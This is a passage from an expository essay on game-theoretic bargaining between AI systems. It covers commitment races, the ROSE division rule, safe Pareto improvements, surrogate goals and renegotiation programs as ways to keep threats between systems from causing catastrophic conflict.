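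Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, didn't know how to generalise the reasoning into a decision theory, even informally. Dai thought the real solution might be a messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky accepted that there was a structural problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution would need. The arithmetic behind the softer policy is therefore clear in simple games, but the policy doesn't follow from any established general theory.

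### What the threatener believed when it committed

Even if B follows the policy perfectly, A may have committed before learning this. DiGiovanni argues that the policy prevents conflict only if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if the other side chooses its own policy as a best response to B's. He doubts that either condition will hold. The first would seem to require agents to reason so alike that one's choice determines the other's. The second is doubtful because B chose its policy independently of A's to avoid being exploited, and B can't be sure that A didn't do the same.

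A may do better by committing to its threat without checking B's policy, because B can respond to what A does. If A checks and threatens only if B would pay, it gets 9 from a payer and 6 from a refuser. If it commits without checking, it gets 9 and 5. Checking is therefore never worse when B's policy is fixed. But if B sees that A is going to check, B can become a refuser and leave A with 6. If B sees that A has already committed without checking, it may decide to pay. Committing then has a higher expected payoff than the 6 from checking if A thinks B will pay with a probability above 25 per cent.

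Suppose A puts that probability at 40 per cent. Committing gives it 6.6 on average, so it commits. B thinks that only 20 per cent of systems like A commit without checking. Never paying gives B 2.6 on average, compared with 1 for paying, so it binds itself to refuse. When they meet, A gets 5 and B gets −3. Both would have preferred the fair deal, but each made the best choice given its beliefs. DiGiovanni describes this as the difference between a strategy that turns out well and one that was the best bet when the agent chose it.

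In 2026, the disagreement came up again in responses to DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which describes two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60 per cent. A defender of the softer policy argued that smart agents would avoid the problem, since a threatener doesn't benefit from threatening someone who follows the policy. DiGiovanni answered that this is true only if the threatener knows about the policy, and that it may have committed while expecting a different one. The softer policy reduces the damage in that case, but in the sabotage example it raises B's average only from −3 to −2.

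A can also use this policy against B. Suppose A regards (9, 1) as fair, perhaps because it accepts Nash's model and only A can make threats. When B insists on (6, 4), A agrees with a probability just below 4/7 and otherwise carries out the sabotage. B then averages slightly less than 1 by insisting, so it would do better to accept (9, 1). Critics of Yudkowsky's argument similarly argued that an opponent can shape B's incentives just as B tries to shape the opponent's. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart agents would not reward attempts to outmanoeuvre one another in this way. The critics asked why most such agents would share that attitude.

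Updateless reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Yudkowsky points out that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn something and still act as its earlier self would have wanted. But agents with different starting beliefs will differ on which information their earlier selves would have wanted them to act on. According to DiGiovanni, two updateless agents that both refuse to let their demands depend on the other's are again playing a simultaneous game of Chicken, in which each has a reason to go straight if it expects the other to swerve.

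*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) deals with the narrower problem of an agent that commits before it has thought of some important possibility. When the agent becomes aware of the possibility, it revises its starting beliefs as if it had known about it all along, and reconsiders its plan. DiGiovanni accepts that this would help a system that had never considered another reasonable standard of fairness. It wouldn't help two systems that had considered every standard and still each expected the other to back down.

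A party can also try to protect itself by refusing to learn what the other party has committed to. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), B may want to adopt a sophisticated policy but not yet be able to prove that it has. Until it can, it might close the channels through which it would learn of A's commitments, so that A gains nothing by rushing to commit. This is risky because A may do the same.

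There are reasons to expect fair policies to be more common than aggressive ones. DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, partly because a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand than an extreme one. Kokotajlo observes in the discussion of his post that bullies have less to gain from bullying when they expect to meet more refusers. He adds that most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is uncommon where governments suppress it. Neither argument includes an estimate of how many AI systems would commit blindly, and whether B should refuse in the sabotage example depends on that number.

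*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) originally argued that a party could resist its opponent's influence by not simulating it before committing. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now proposes only to keep slightly incompatible demands from escalating into disaster. A commenter on DiGiovanni's model worked out a rule of this kind for two parties that each demand 51 of 100 units. Each party destroys whatever the other takes above 49, plus half a unit for every unit by which its own share falls short of its demand. The extra half unit ensures that making a higher demand carries some risk. Both end up with 47 units, so the clash wastes only 6. But the waste grows quickly as the demands overlap more. If both demand 60, each gets 20, and if both demand two thirds or more,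 nothing is left.

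## The ROSE value, a division rule that ignores the power to destroy

B's policy of refusing deters A only if A knows about it before committing. But if both systems used a division rule under which threats gained them nothing, neither would have a reason to make any. The most developed attempt at such a rule is the ROSE value (Random-Order Surplus Extraction), which Diffractor proposed in 2022.

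The rule is designed to meet a condition called threat resistance. Suppose each party receives buttons that destroy payoffs, its own or anyone else's. Pressing them takes no resources and doesn't limit what else a party can do, and one party's buttons may be far stronger than another's. Threat resistance requires the division to be the same as if the buttons didn't exist.

Nash's model fails this test. If neither system in the sabotage example could sabotage, but A had a button that destroyed 100 units of B's payoff at no loss to A, the division would move from (6, 4) to (56, −46).

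### When only one party can act

Diffractor began with a case in which B chooses what happens and A can only pay. Suppose B controls a machine that both systems would like to use:

| B's option | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run its own job | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Run a shared job | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Wipe A's data | −30 | 20 | −10 |

Left alone, B would run its own job and get 40. Under the ROSE value, A pays B 10 units to run the shared job instead. B ends up with 40, the most it could have had by acting only in its own interest, and A gets the remaining 50.

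Under Nash's rule, B would threaten to wipe A's data and end up with 70.

A natural alternative is to treat B's favourite option as the fallback and split the gain evenly, which gives B 60. If B came to value wiping the data at 40.01 instead of 20, wiping would become its favourite option by 0.01, and its share would jump from 60 to about 80. Under the ROSE value, B's share would rise from 40 to 40.01.

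In this one-sided case, Diffractor proved that the ROSE value is the only division that meets five conditions:

- Each party gets at least what it can guarantee itself.
- A new option that only duplicates what B could already do changes nothing.
- The parties reach the largest possible total.
- A new option never lowers B's share.
- Free buttons that destroy payoffs change nothing.

The proof starts from a simpler game and turns it into the real one. Suppose B has only two options, the shared job and a button that gives A 50 and B 40. B can guarantee itself 40 by pressing the button, and A gets at least 50 whatever B does. Their payoffs can total at most 90, so the division must be (50, 40).

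If B now gets the free destruction buttons, the division stays the same by the last condition. Adding B's other two options also changes nothing, because B could already produce the payoffs of both by pressing the special button and destroying some of the result. Removing the special button and the destruction buttons then leaves the original game. B has lost options, so it can't get more than 40, but it can still guarantee itself 40 by running its own job. A must therefore get the other 50.

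Nash's rule meets the other four conditions in this case, so only threat resistance separates the two rules. Someone who thinks B should gain from being able to wipe A's data can reject that condition, and then need not accept the proof's conclusion.

### When both parties can act

Suppose A commits to a plan, and B will respond with whatever is best for B. A can improve on this by paying B just enough to choose the response with the largest total instead. A then keeps the difference between that total and the most B could have got for itself. Let E₁ be the largest difference A can achieve with any of its plans:

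E₁ = max over A's plans of [largest total B could produce − most B could get for itself].

E₂ is the same quantity for B, and T is the largest total the two can reach together. The ROSE value is

A gets T/2 + (E₁ − E₂)/2 and B gets T/2 + (E₂ − E₁)/2.

In words, each party gets half the largest total, plus or minus half the difference between what the two could extract by moving first.

Destruction buttons have no effect because they lower the largest total and the other player's best payoff by the same amount. In the sabotage example, if A builds, the largest total is 10 and B's best payoff is 4, so A can extract 6. If A also destroys 100 units of B's payoff, the largest total becomes −90 and B's best payoff becomes −96, so A can still extract only 6.

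The formula averages the payoffs from two games, one in which A moves first and one in which B does. In the earlier game of Chicken, the party that moves first commits to going straight. The other would then swerve, which leaves the first party with 7. But the second party can offer a better deal, in which both swerve, for a total of 12, and it transfers enough to the first party to bring it up to 7, keeping 5 for itself. Each party gets 7 in one game and 5 in the other, so the ROSE value is (6, 6).

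The second party sees the probabilities in the first party's plan but not the choice drawn from them. Diffractor added this restriction because of a guessing game in which A wins 1 from B if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't, but can also pass and win 0.5. B can limit its expected loss to 0.5 by tossing its coin to choose a side at random. If the second party could see the first party's actual choice, A would win 0.5 when moving first and 1 when moving second, so B would lose 0.75 on average across the two orders.

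The rule also assumes that the second party makes its best response to the first party's move. A cleverer second party could choose a policy for how it responds, to influence the first. The first party could then choose a policy for dealing with such policies, and so on. Diffractor argues that at the higher levels each party's best strategy is to do as much harm as it can unless the other surrenders, and therefore uses only the lowest level. The ROSE value avoids commitment races by assuming that each party moves first half the time, whatever either has committed to.

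The same division can also be reached from a fallback. Suppose each driver in Chicken thinks a fair split gives itself 7 and the other driver 5, and uses Yudkowsky's softer policy to keep the other from getting more than 5. The fallback is then (5, 5), and splitting the remaining 2 units evenly gives (6, 6).

When both parties can act, a new option can lower a party's share. If A's car has no steering wheel, the largest total is only 9, but A gets 7 of it. With a steering wheel, A gets 6. Diffractor accepts this, having already argued that the CoCo value rewards threats because it requires that new options never hurt a party. The ROSE value guarantees that extra options won't hurt a party, but only in the game where that party moves first.

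### The sabotage example

If A builds, it can extract 10 − 4 = 6, as above. If it sabotages, the largest total is 2 and B's best payoff is −3, so A can extract 2 − (−3) = 5. E₁ is therefore 6. B can extract 10 − 6 = 4 if it builds and 2 − 0 = 2 if it sabotages, so E₂ is 4. The division is (5 + 1, 5 − 1), or (6, 4).

Both parties extract the most by building, so the ROSE value is the same whether neither, one or both can sabotage. The next table compares the rules when B can only build.

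| What A can do besides building | Nash's rule | Equilibrium fallback | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, at a cost to A of 1 | (9, 1) | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
| Sabotage, with a gain to A of 0.1 | (9.55, 0.45) | (9.55, 0.45) | (6.1, 3.9) |
| Destroy 100 units of B's payoff for free | (56, −46) | From (6, 4) to (56, −46) | (6, 4) |

The second row shows the ROSE value's main advantage over equilibrium fallbacks. In that row, A really would sabotage B, so both other rules make B give up almost everything. Under the ROSE value, B gives A the 0.1 units that A would have gained from the sabotage. In the third row, A doesn't care whether it presses the button, so both pressing it and leaving it alone are equilibria.

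A would also gain much less by changing its goals so that it enjoyed harming B. If it came to value the sabotage 0.1 more than building, it would gain 0.1.

### What happens to the disagreement point

In a pure bargaining problem, the parties either agree on an outcome or take a fixed fallback. Each party's limit is the most it could get while the other still gets at least its own fallback. A ROSE point is a point on the Pareto frontier where both parties fall short of their limits by the same amount. If their payoffs have no common unit, the slope of the frontier at that point gives the conversion rate.

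The fallback therefore matters only because it caps what each side can ask for. In the dispute over 100 units of computing capacity, A expects 50 from a fight and B expects 25, so A can't ask for more than 75 and B can't ask for more than 50. At (62.5, 37.5) each side gets 12.5 less than its maximum, so this is the ROSE point. It is also Nash's solution. The two rules give different divisions when a fight becomes so bad for B that B would rather give up the whole stake.

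| Fallback | Nash's rule | ROSE point |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 25) | (62.5, 37.5) | (62.5, 37.5) |
| (50, 0) | (75, 25) | (75, 25) |
| (50, −20) | (85, 15) | (75, 25) |
| (50, −50) | (100, 0) | (75, 25) |

Once B's fallback reaches 0, A's limit is the full 100 units, and making the fight worse for B can't raise that limit. Diffractor illustrates this with two parties who have settled on a deal and then discover that sharks will eat them if they disagree. They should keep the same deal, unless one of them had been relying on its old fallback to limit the other's demands.

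Every ROSE point is also at least as good for both parties as tossing a coin to decide who gets its limit. In the last row, the coin toss gives A 100 or 50 and B 0 or 50, for an average of (75, 25). Nash's division of (100, 0) is worse for B than the coin toss. On a straight frontier the ROSE point equals the coin toss, but on a curved one it can be better for both. Diffractor suggests the comparison as a practical check on any proposed deal. The coin toss also gives neither party a reason to lie about which outcome it prefers, since either party might get what it asks for.

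### Threats that still pay

Unlike a destruction button, which lowers B's payoff whatever B does, a robber's threat harms the victim only if the victim refuses. Diffractor points out that under the ROSE value, such threats still benefit whoever makes them.

Suppose one of B's moves is to hand over some of its capacity, and A can commit to building if B hands over 3 units and sabotaging otherwise. B's best response is to comply and keep 1. The total is still 10, so A can extract 9 instead of 6, and the division becomes (7.5, 2.5). A gains half of what it demanded. It would gain the same if the sabotage did ten times as much damage to B, because the damage only limits how much A can demand.

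| Who makes a conditional threat | E₁ | E₂ | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 4 | (6, 4) |
| A, demanding 3 | 9 | 4 | (7.5, 2.5) |
| A, demanding 7 | 13 | 4 | (9.5, 0.5) |
| A, demanding 7, and B, demanding 6 | 13 | 10 | (6.5, 3.5) |

Seven units is the most A can demand, since B would then be no better off complying than suffering the sabotage. In that row B gets less than the 1 unit it would get under Nash's rule. Nash's formula counts A's own loss from the sabotage against A, but E₁ leaves that loss out because it is calculated on the assumption that B complies. In the last row, each party can extract everything above what the other can guarantee itself, so the result is an even mixture of total victory for A and total victory for B. That gives (6.5, 3.5), the same as the guaranteed fallback.

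Diffractor expected the damage to be smaller, because under the ROSE value a party can never get more than its highest possible payoff in the game without side payments. That cap protects B if B could only hand over money outside the game, but protects it much less if a move in the game can transfer the contested resource itself, as is possible with computing capacity.

A commenter doubted that a rule should ignore every conditional harm. If B guards its gold, stealing becomes worse for A, but A shouldn't be entitled to a division that ignores the guard. Another reader noted that conditional threats are hard to tell apart from conditional rewards, which is the baseline problem again. The destruction buttons avoided this problem because they made things worse whatever the other party did.

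In a comment on the proposal, Diffractor announced a rule that seemed to resist conditional threats, then found that it didn't, and then reported a second rule that "provably evades" them. By December 2024, Diffractor had posted on other subjects, including updateless decision theory, but had not published the second rule or its proof.

### The baker's objection

A rule that gives a player nothing for the power to destroy may also give it very little for the power to help. A commenter imagined a baker who has already made some bread and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. The baker gets nothing from either option, so under the ROSE value the customer needs to pay only a cent, and it is unclear how the baker could make a profit.

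The commenter suggested that the baker and the customer could make a deal before the baking. If the ingredients cost $1 and the customer were sure to want bread, the customer would promise $1.01. If there were only a 50 per cent chance that the customer would want it, they could promise $2.02, payable only if they did. This covers the baker's costs on average, but the average profit is still a cent.

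The same thing happens in the Kalais' example, where one party can spend 1 dollar to earn the other party 101 dollars. Under the ROSE value, the helper gets only its dollar back and the other party keeps the remaining 100, which Nash's rule would split evenly.

Yet Diffractor also states that if a seller values a widget at $5 and a buyer values it at $13, the ROSE price is $9, halfway between. The two results differ because in the widget sale nothing changes hands unless both agree on a price. If the baker could commit to keeping the bread unless paid, the baker would get half of what it is worth to the customer. But this conditional commitment has the same form as A's threat to sabotage unless B hands over 3 units. The same feature of the rule therefore lets the extortionist profit and the baker get paid for bread, so a rule that made such extortion entirely unprofitable would need another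 way to distinguish the two cases.

### Several answers, or possibly none

The ROSE value is a single division when side payments are possible, but without them a bargaining problem can have several ROSE points. Suppose the fallback is (0, 0), the frontier runs in straight lines through (0, 10), (6, 9), (9, 6) and (10, 0), and both parties have a limit of 10. Then (7.5, 7.5) is a ROSE point because each party is 2.5 short of its limit. At (6, 9), A is 4 short and B is 1 short, but this is also a ROSE point because one unit for B can count as 4 units for A at that corner, which makes the shortfalls equal. This problem has five ROSE points, with payoffs for A ranging from 5 to about 9.2, whereas Nash's rule gives only (7.5, 7.5).

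Diffractor would have the parties bargain again over which point to choose, with a fallback that gives each of them what it gets at its worst ROSE point. In this example the new fallback is (5, 5), each party's limit drops to about 9.2, and only (7.5, 7.5) is left. In other cases the parties might need many rounds, but each round should leave less to argue about. Diffractor hasn't proved that the process works in general. A commenter objected that one obstinate party could still threaten to destroy everything over the small amount still in dispute. Diffractor replied that the others can at least make sure it doesn't gain by this.

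In more complicated games without side payments, a ROSE point may not exist. Diffractor proved a theorem that guarantees such points for a family of division rules, but the ROSE value fails one of its conditions, which is that a party able to benefit others must gain something even when its own payoff is given no weight. Under the ROSE value, the others give such a party only the minimum needed to win its help, and this minimum shrinks to zero, much as it does for the baker.

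Groups of three or more caused a different problem. Diffractor first treated each coalition as one large party, as Harsanyi had done, and tested the idea on a household that shares its home with a bomb, which counts as a party. The bomb gets −1 if it doesn't explode, and everyone gets 0 if it does. The bomb can guarantee itself 0 by exploding, but this version of the rule gave it close to −1, so it would have exploded. In the final version, the parties move in a random order and each claims what it adds to those before it. Everyone then gets at least what they can guarantee themselves, and destruction buttons still have no effect.

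The ROSE value also has no version yet for parties with private information, although the Kalais extended the CoCo value to some such cases. This is a serious omission for AI systems that hide their strengths from each other.

Diffractor also has no argument that agents would arrive at the ROSE value by pursuing their own goals. The value is easier to defend as a norm that parties could adopt in advance, or as a division that strangers might both think of. DiGiovanni's 2026 model of AI bargaining doesn't assume that the systems will coordinate on a shared division rule, and without one they could make incompatible demands.

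## The view that threats should be made harmless to carry out

Refusing to pay and using the ROSE value both keep threats from changing the division of gains. Another approach lets threats affect the division but tries to reduce the damage when talks fail. In the sabotage example, if only A can commit to sabotage and B gives in, the result is still (9, 1). But if B refuses and A carries out its threat, B no longer falls from 4 to −3.

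The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a list of research on the subject, traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann published the first account of it in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

### What makes an improvement safe

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, illustrate it with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each can raise an army or not, and can demand the desert or hold back. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both arm, which leaves them with these payoffs:

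| | B demands | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands** | (−3, −3) | (2, 0) |
| **A holds back** | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |

Each country leaves the choice to a negotiator whose judgement it trusts more than its own. Even brilliant negotiators may both demand the desert, which leads to war.

Suppose the countries agree to instruct their negotiators differently. Neither will raise an army, and a country that wants to demand the desert will send only its leader. If both leaders turn up, nobody fights, and the outcome is worth 1 to each country. But the countries tell the negotiators to treat it as −3, for instance by cutting their pay to match. The negotiators now face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. If those choices would have led to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, the countries' payoffs are unchanged.

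The argument assumes that the negotiators never choose an option if another is better no matter what the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and payoff scales. Each country must also make its instruction conditional on the other's, since otherwise it could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each negotiator demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in 16 and each country averages 0.75. The new instructions raise that average to 1. The countries can see that the instructions won't leave them worse off even if they don't know how often war would have happened.

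Bargainers can accept a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) without agreeing on what is fair, because it improves on each possible outcome separately. Settling a game of Chicken by tossing a coin, by contrast, can lead to a dispute. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, two drivers who each expect the other to swerve will both think the coin toss leaves them worse off. Even a driver who doesn't expect the other to swerve has a reason to claim otherwise. With an SPI, the two AI systems that each locked in a demand for 60 per cent could go on disagreeing about the split and still both prefer a less harmful way to disagree.

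Sometimes one party can make the change alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource that the second robot manages. The first robot would always steal from this resource, so the second restricts access, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal but tell it to choose between projects as if access were still restricted. The second robot then has no reason to restrict access, and both owners do better.

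### Surrogate goals

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes a defense against extortion that the target can adopt alone. In his example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays. She adopts an additional goal, caring intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. This is a surrogate goal, which an agent adopts so that threats target it instead of what the agent really values.

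In the sabotage example, the procedure would go like this:

1. Before anyone threatens it, B builds a successor that hates platinum spheres as much as it hates sabotage, and puts the successor in charge.
2. A verifies that the successor really has this goal.
3. A threatens to make a sphere unless B pays 3 units.
4. The successor pays exactly as often as B would have paid to prevent sabotage.
5. If the successor refuses, A makes the sphere, and B's project goes ahead undamaged.

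Suppose A loses 0.9 units by making the sphere, slightly less than the 1 unit it loses by sabotage. The table gives average payoffs, with B's measured by its original goals.

| How often B concedes | A threatens sabotage | A threatens to make a sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Always | (9, 1) | (9, 1) |
| Half the time | (7, −1) | (7.05, 2.5) |
| A quarter of the time | (6, −2) | (6.08, 3.25) |
| Never | (5, −3) | (5.1, 4) |

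A prefers to threaten the sphere because it then loses a little less if B refuses. B gains much more, except in the first row, where A never carries out its threat.

B still loses 3 units whenever it concedes. Baumann accepts this and says that surrogate goals solve only one part of the problem, the risk that someone carries out a terrible threat. B can combine a surrogate goal with a policy of refusing, since the surrogate works with any rate of concession. At the 25 per cent rate that Yudkowsky's softer policy allows, the surrogate raises B's average payoff from −2 to 3.25 if A makes the threat anyway. However, A loses slightly less by carrying out the surrogate threat, so B would have to lower the rate to about 23 per cent to keep A from gaining by making it.

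The successor's sincerity matters because B now does best by its original goals if it never concedes, since refusing gives it 4 and conceding gives it 1. If A expected B to refuse, A would go back to threatening sabotage. B therefore has to bind itself to act as if the sphere matters. Adopting a new goal is one way to do this, but the Center on Long-Term Risk notes in its 2026 research agenda that a narrower commitment would be enough. B only has to concede to a threat against the surrogate as often as it would to an equally credible threat against its real goals. Baumann adds that an updateless agent could follow this policy without changing its goals.

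Baumann doubts that people can deliberately change what they care about in this way, but thinks AI systems might be able to. If a system that serves people cares about human lives, a rival's most effective threat against it might be to kill people. Baumann also suggests choosing a surrogate goal such that carrying out a threat against it would do some good by the system's original goals, but he considers this version especially fragile.

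### Renegotiation after a failed bargain

Renegotiation changes what happens after the parties fail to agree. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor system by submitting programs to a server. A's program demands a 50 per cent share of the successor's values. B's program demands 80 per cent and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands are incompatible, so the device goes off.

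Both could wrap their programs in a renegotiation program, which DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define as follows:

1. The program reads the other side's program. If that isn't a renegotiation program, it bargains in its original way.
2. If it is, the program works out what would happen if both original programs played each other.
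3. Each program proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both.
4. If the proposals match, both carry out that outcome. Otherwise they carry out the original one.

A and B would still demand 50 and 80 per cent. But once those demands clashed, both programs might propose that each side try to take over without a doomsday device, or that they simulate a war and abide by its result. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat as a historical precedent, though it differs in important ways.

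### Whether each party would want to take part

Parties may all decline a change that would benefit everyone if they all adopted it. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore asked when each party would individually choose renegotiation, given its beliefs about the other's program. They allowed these beliefs to be wrong, because mistaken beliefs are what make bargaining fail.

In one example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their employers. Slot 1 gives payoffs of (3, 1), slot 2 gives (1, 3) and slot 3 gives (1, 1). If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both get 0. This may happen because each assistant insists on its employer's favourite slot, expecting the other to yield.

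Suppose the first assistant adds a willingness to renegotiate. If the second doesn't renegotiate, or proposes something different, the first assistant's original program runs. If the proposals match, the first assistant does at least as well as before. The addition can therefore hurt the first assistant only if the second treats it worse for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each party is certain this won't happen, and that a party indifferent between renegotiating and not will renegotiate. Under these assumptions, each party is willing to use some renegotiation program.

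The proposals still have to match, which could bring back the original bargaining problem. One assistant might propose slot 1 after a failure and the other slot 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by letting each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other's program. If the two sets overlap, a rule chooses an efficient point in the overlap. The parties must use the same rule, but they have no reason to fight over which one, because each can get the same results under any rule by adjusting its set.

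The sets overlap because each party can safely include some generous outcomes. A party's full-concession payoff is what it gets in the efficient deal it likes least. If bargaining fails, each party can offer to raise the other to the other's full-concession payoff, on the reasoning that the other could have had that much by giving in, so it gains nothing by bargaining harder to get it. If both do this, neither ends up below its full-concession payoff. In the meeting example, slot 3 gives each side exactly that payoff.

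DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that any program that would leave someone below this level has an extended version that its user likes at least as much, and that if all parties use the extended versions, none falls below that level. The proof further assumes each party is certain that, if it adds these outcomes to its set, the other will respond only by adding some of the same outcomes. They also showed that the guarantee can't be raised in general, since there are always beliefs under which the parties get no more than this.

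In the sabotage example, suppose the efficient deals run from (4, 6) to (9, 1), so B's full-concession payoff is 1. If A demands 9 and B refuses, the original outcome is (5, −3). Renegotiation can't lower A's payoff, and the theorem gives B at least 1, so the result is at least (5, 1). The systems could reach (5, 1) by drawing lots that lead to sabotage half the time and having A pay B half a unit.

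The theorem's guarantee protects against conflicts that are worse than surrender, which are the ones that most concern the Center on Long-Term Risk. In the dispute over 100 units of computing capacity, a system that concedes everything gets 0, while fighting gives A 50 and B 25 on average, so the guarantee adds nothing. If each side instead lost 80 units in a war, A would expect −20 and B −40, and the guarantee would raise both to at least 0.

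In the sabotage example, B gets 1 if it concedes and at least 1 if it refuses, so it has nothing to lose by refusing once it can count on A's offer. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that the published algorithm makes the offer too freely and so invites exploitation. It expects that making the offer conditional on the other side's behaviour will fix this, but has not yet confirmed it formally.

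DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that the parties commit simultaneously, know each other's payoffs and can read each other's code exactly. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work in which the main argument seems to hold without simultaneous commitment. The assumption of exact code reading may be harder to drop, since A has to check how B's program would have behaved if A had not taken part.

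### Whether safer conflict leads to higher demands

Each party has less reason to avoid a failed bargain if failure does less damage. A system that expects a simulated war rather than a real one might demand 60 units instead of 50. Its opponent could foresee this and refuse to agree to the simulation.

The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two conditions that might prevent this. Under participation independence, A makes the same demands as it would have if B had not taken part. B then has no reason to stay out, because staying out wouldn't make A ask for less. Under foreknowledge independence, A makes the same demands as it would have if it had known in advance that B would not take part.

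A can meet the first condition but break the second. Suppose A demands 60 units from everyone because it expects most opponents to accept a simulated war, but would have demanded 50 if it had expected none to. B can't lower the demand by staying out. But a third system, C, which insists on 45 and also stays out, would have reached a deal with A at 50 and now ends up in a real war. The option of a simulated war has made real conflict with outsiders more likely.

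Renegotiation programs meet the first condition by design, because the original demand stays in the program whether or not the other side renegotiates. The second condition is harder to guarantee because it concerns everything that happened before the program was written. For example, developers who know that a surrogate goal will protect their system might train it to be a tougher bargainer. The Center on Long-Term Risk leaves open whether the second condition is necessary.

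A surrogate goal may work better if B adopts it before deciding how to respond to threats, because the decision then falls to a successor that really does fear the sphere. If the original B or its developers decide instead, they can choose a tough policy knowing that nothing they value is at risk. Suppose they set the successor to give in to sphere threats only 10 per cent of the time, while B would still give in to sabotage threats half the time. A then averages 5.49 by threatening the sphere and 7 by threatening sabotage, so it threatens sabotage.

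### Whether the threatener will aim at the surrogate

A surrogate goal fails if A would rather threaten B's original goal. Baumann wants the surrogate to be neutral, so that threatening B is neither more nor less attractive than before. If threats become less attractive, threateners may punish B for adopting the surrogate by attacking its original goals. If threats become more attractive, B will receive more of them. Even Alice's surrogate might invite extra extortion, because death threats are illegal and threats to make a sphere are not.

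Neutrality is hard to achieve when only A knows how much it would lose, for instance in reputation, by carrying out each threat. Baumann (2019) models this situation in *Surrogate goals and private information*. B can ensure that A prefers to target the surrogate by reducing what A would lose by doing so, but Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that this worsens B's bargaining position.

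Suppose B concedes 20 per cent of the time. Threatening sabotage then gives A an average payoff of 5.8, less than the 6 it gets by making no threat. If violating B's chosen surrogate lowers A's payoff by only 0.5, threatening the surrogate gives A an average of 6.2, so A makes a threat it would not have made before, and B's average drops from 4 to 3.4. Against a system that would have threatened sabotage anyway, the surrogate raises B's average from −2.2 to 3.4. If every system threatens the surrogate, B gains on average as long as more than about one in ten would otherwise have threatened sabotage.

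A might also threaten both goals at once to put more pressure on B. Baumann therefore prefers a surrogate without an upper limit, such as one that gets worse as the sphere gets larger, so that a threatener can raise the stakes without adding sabotage. A surrogate also cannot deflect harm that A profits from, as in the earlier case where A got 6.1 by sabotaging.

The problem is harder when there is more than one potential victim. If B and C care about the same thing but choose different surrogates, A can pressure both at once only by threatening the thing itself. They could choose the same surrogate, but the choice is arbitrary, and they may be unable to communicate.

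A must also believe that B cares about the surrogate. Observers usually learn what an agent values from what it spends effort on, and B doesn't want to waste effort on spheres. Baumann sees a direct conflict between convincing A and saving that effort, unless developers can build AI systems whose goals others can inspect. B also has a reason to hide the new goal after adopting it, so it should announce the change beforehand.

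### Improvements that others can check afterwards

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, avoid the need to inspect anyone's goals. They study commitments that an observer can check by watching what the parties do, so courts or a concern for reputation could enforce them. In one version, the parties commit to what they will do in reality for each combination of choices in a token game. They then play the token game, which consists only of writing down a choice.

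An example from their 2026 paper uses a version of Chicken in which B can also concede. Conceding gives A 8 and B nothing. B would never choose it, because swerving is always better for B, but it offers a larger total than any other outcome. The drivers write "straight" or "swerve" on paper and agree on the following results:

| What they write | Ordinary Chicken | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "straight" | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) |
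| Only A writes "straight" | (5, 1) | (5, 3) |
| Only B writes "straight" | (1, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Both write "swerve" | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

For example, if only A writes "straight", B concedes and A pays B 3 units. If both write "straight", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of crashing. Every payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same incentives as before, and neither is worse off than in the original game, whatever they would have done there.

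The crash has to remain bad because the drivers are now playing for their real payoffs. If they removed the crash altogether, both would write "straight" more often. A surrogate goal can make the conflict almost harmless because the successor fears something other than the actual harm. Token games reduce the harm less, but their commitments are easier to check.

Outsiders can sometimes make up the difference. Without the option to concede, the drivers can sell a bettor a contract that pays 24 units if both write "straight". If both do, they swerve instead of crashing, pay the bettor, and settle up so that each ends with −9, the same as in a crash. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each driver writes "straight" one time in six, so the contract is worth two thirds of a unit. The drivers share that price whatever they write. The scheme is like insurance in reverse, since the drivers receive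 money first and pay out after a disaster. They must make no other commitments before the sale, because they could otherwise raise the price by promising to drive recklessly.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often such schemes are available by generating 50,000 random two-party games for each size from three to nine options per party. Token games with payments between the parties produced larger improvements than earlier methods, and produced them much more often. Payments also tended to make the selection problem harder, since the parties had more to gain by holding out for a favourable improvement. The payoffs in these games were random, so they may not resemble those in a real conflict.

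### The gap in the justification

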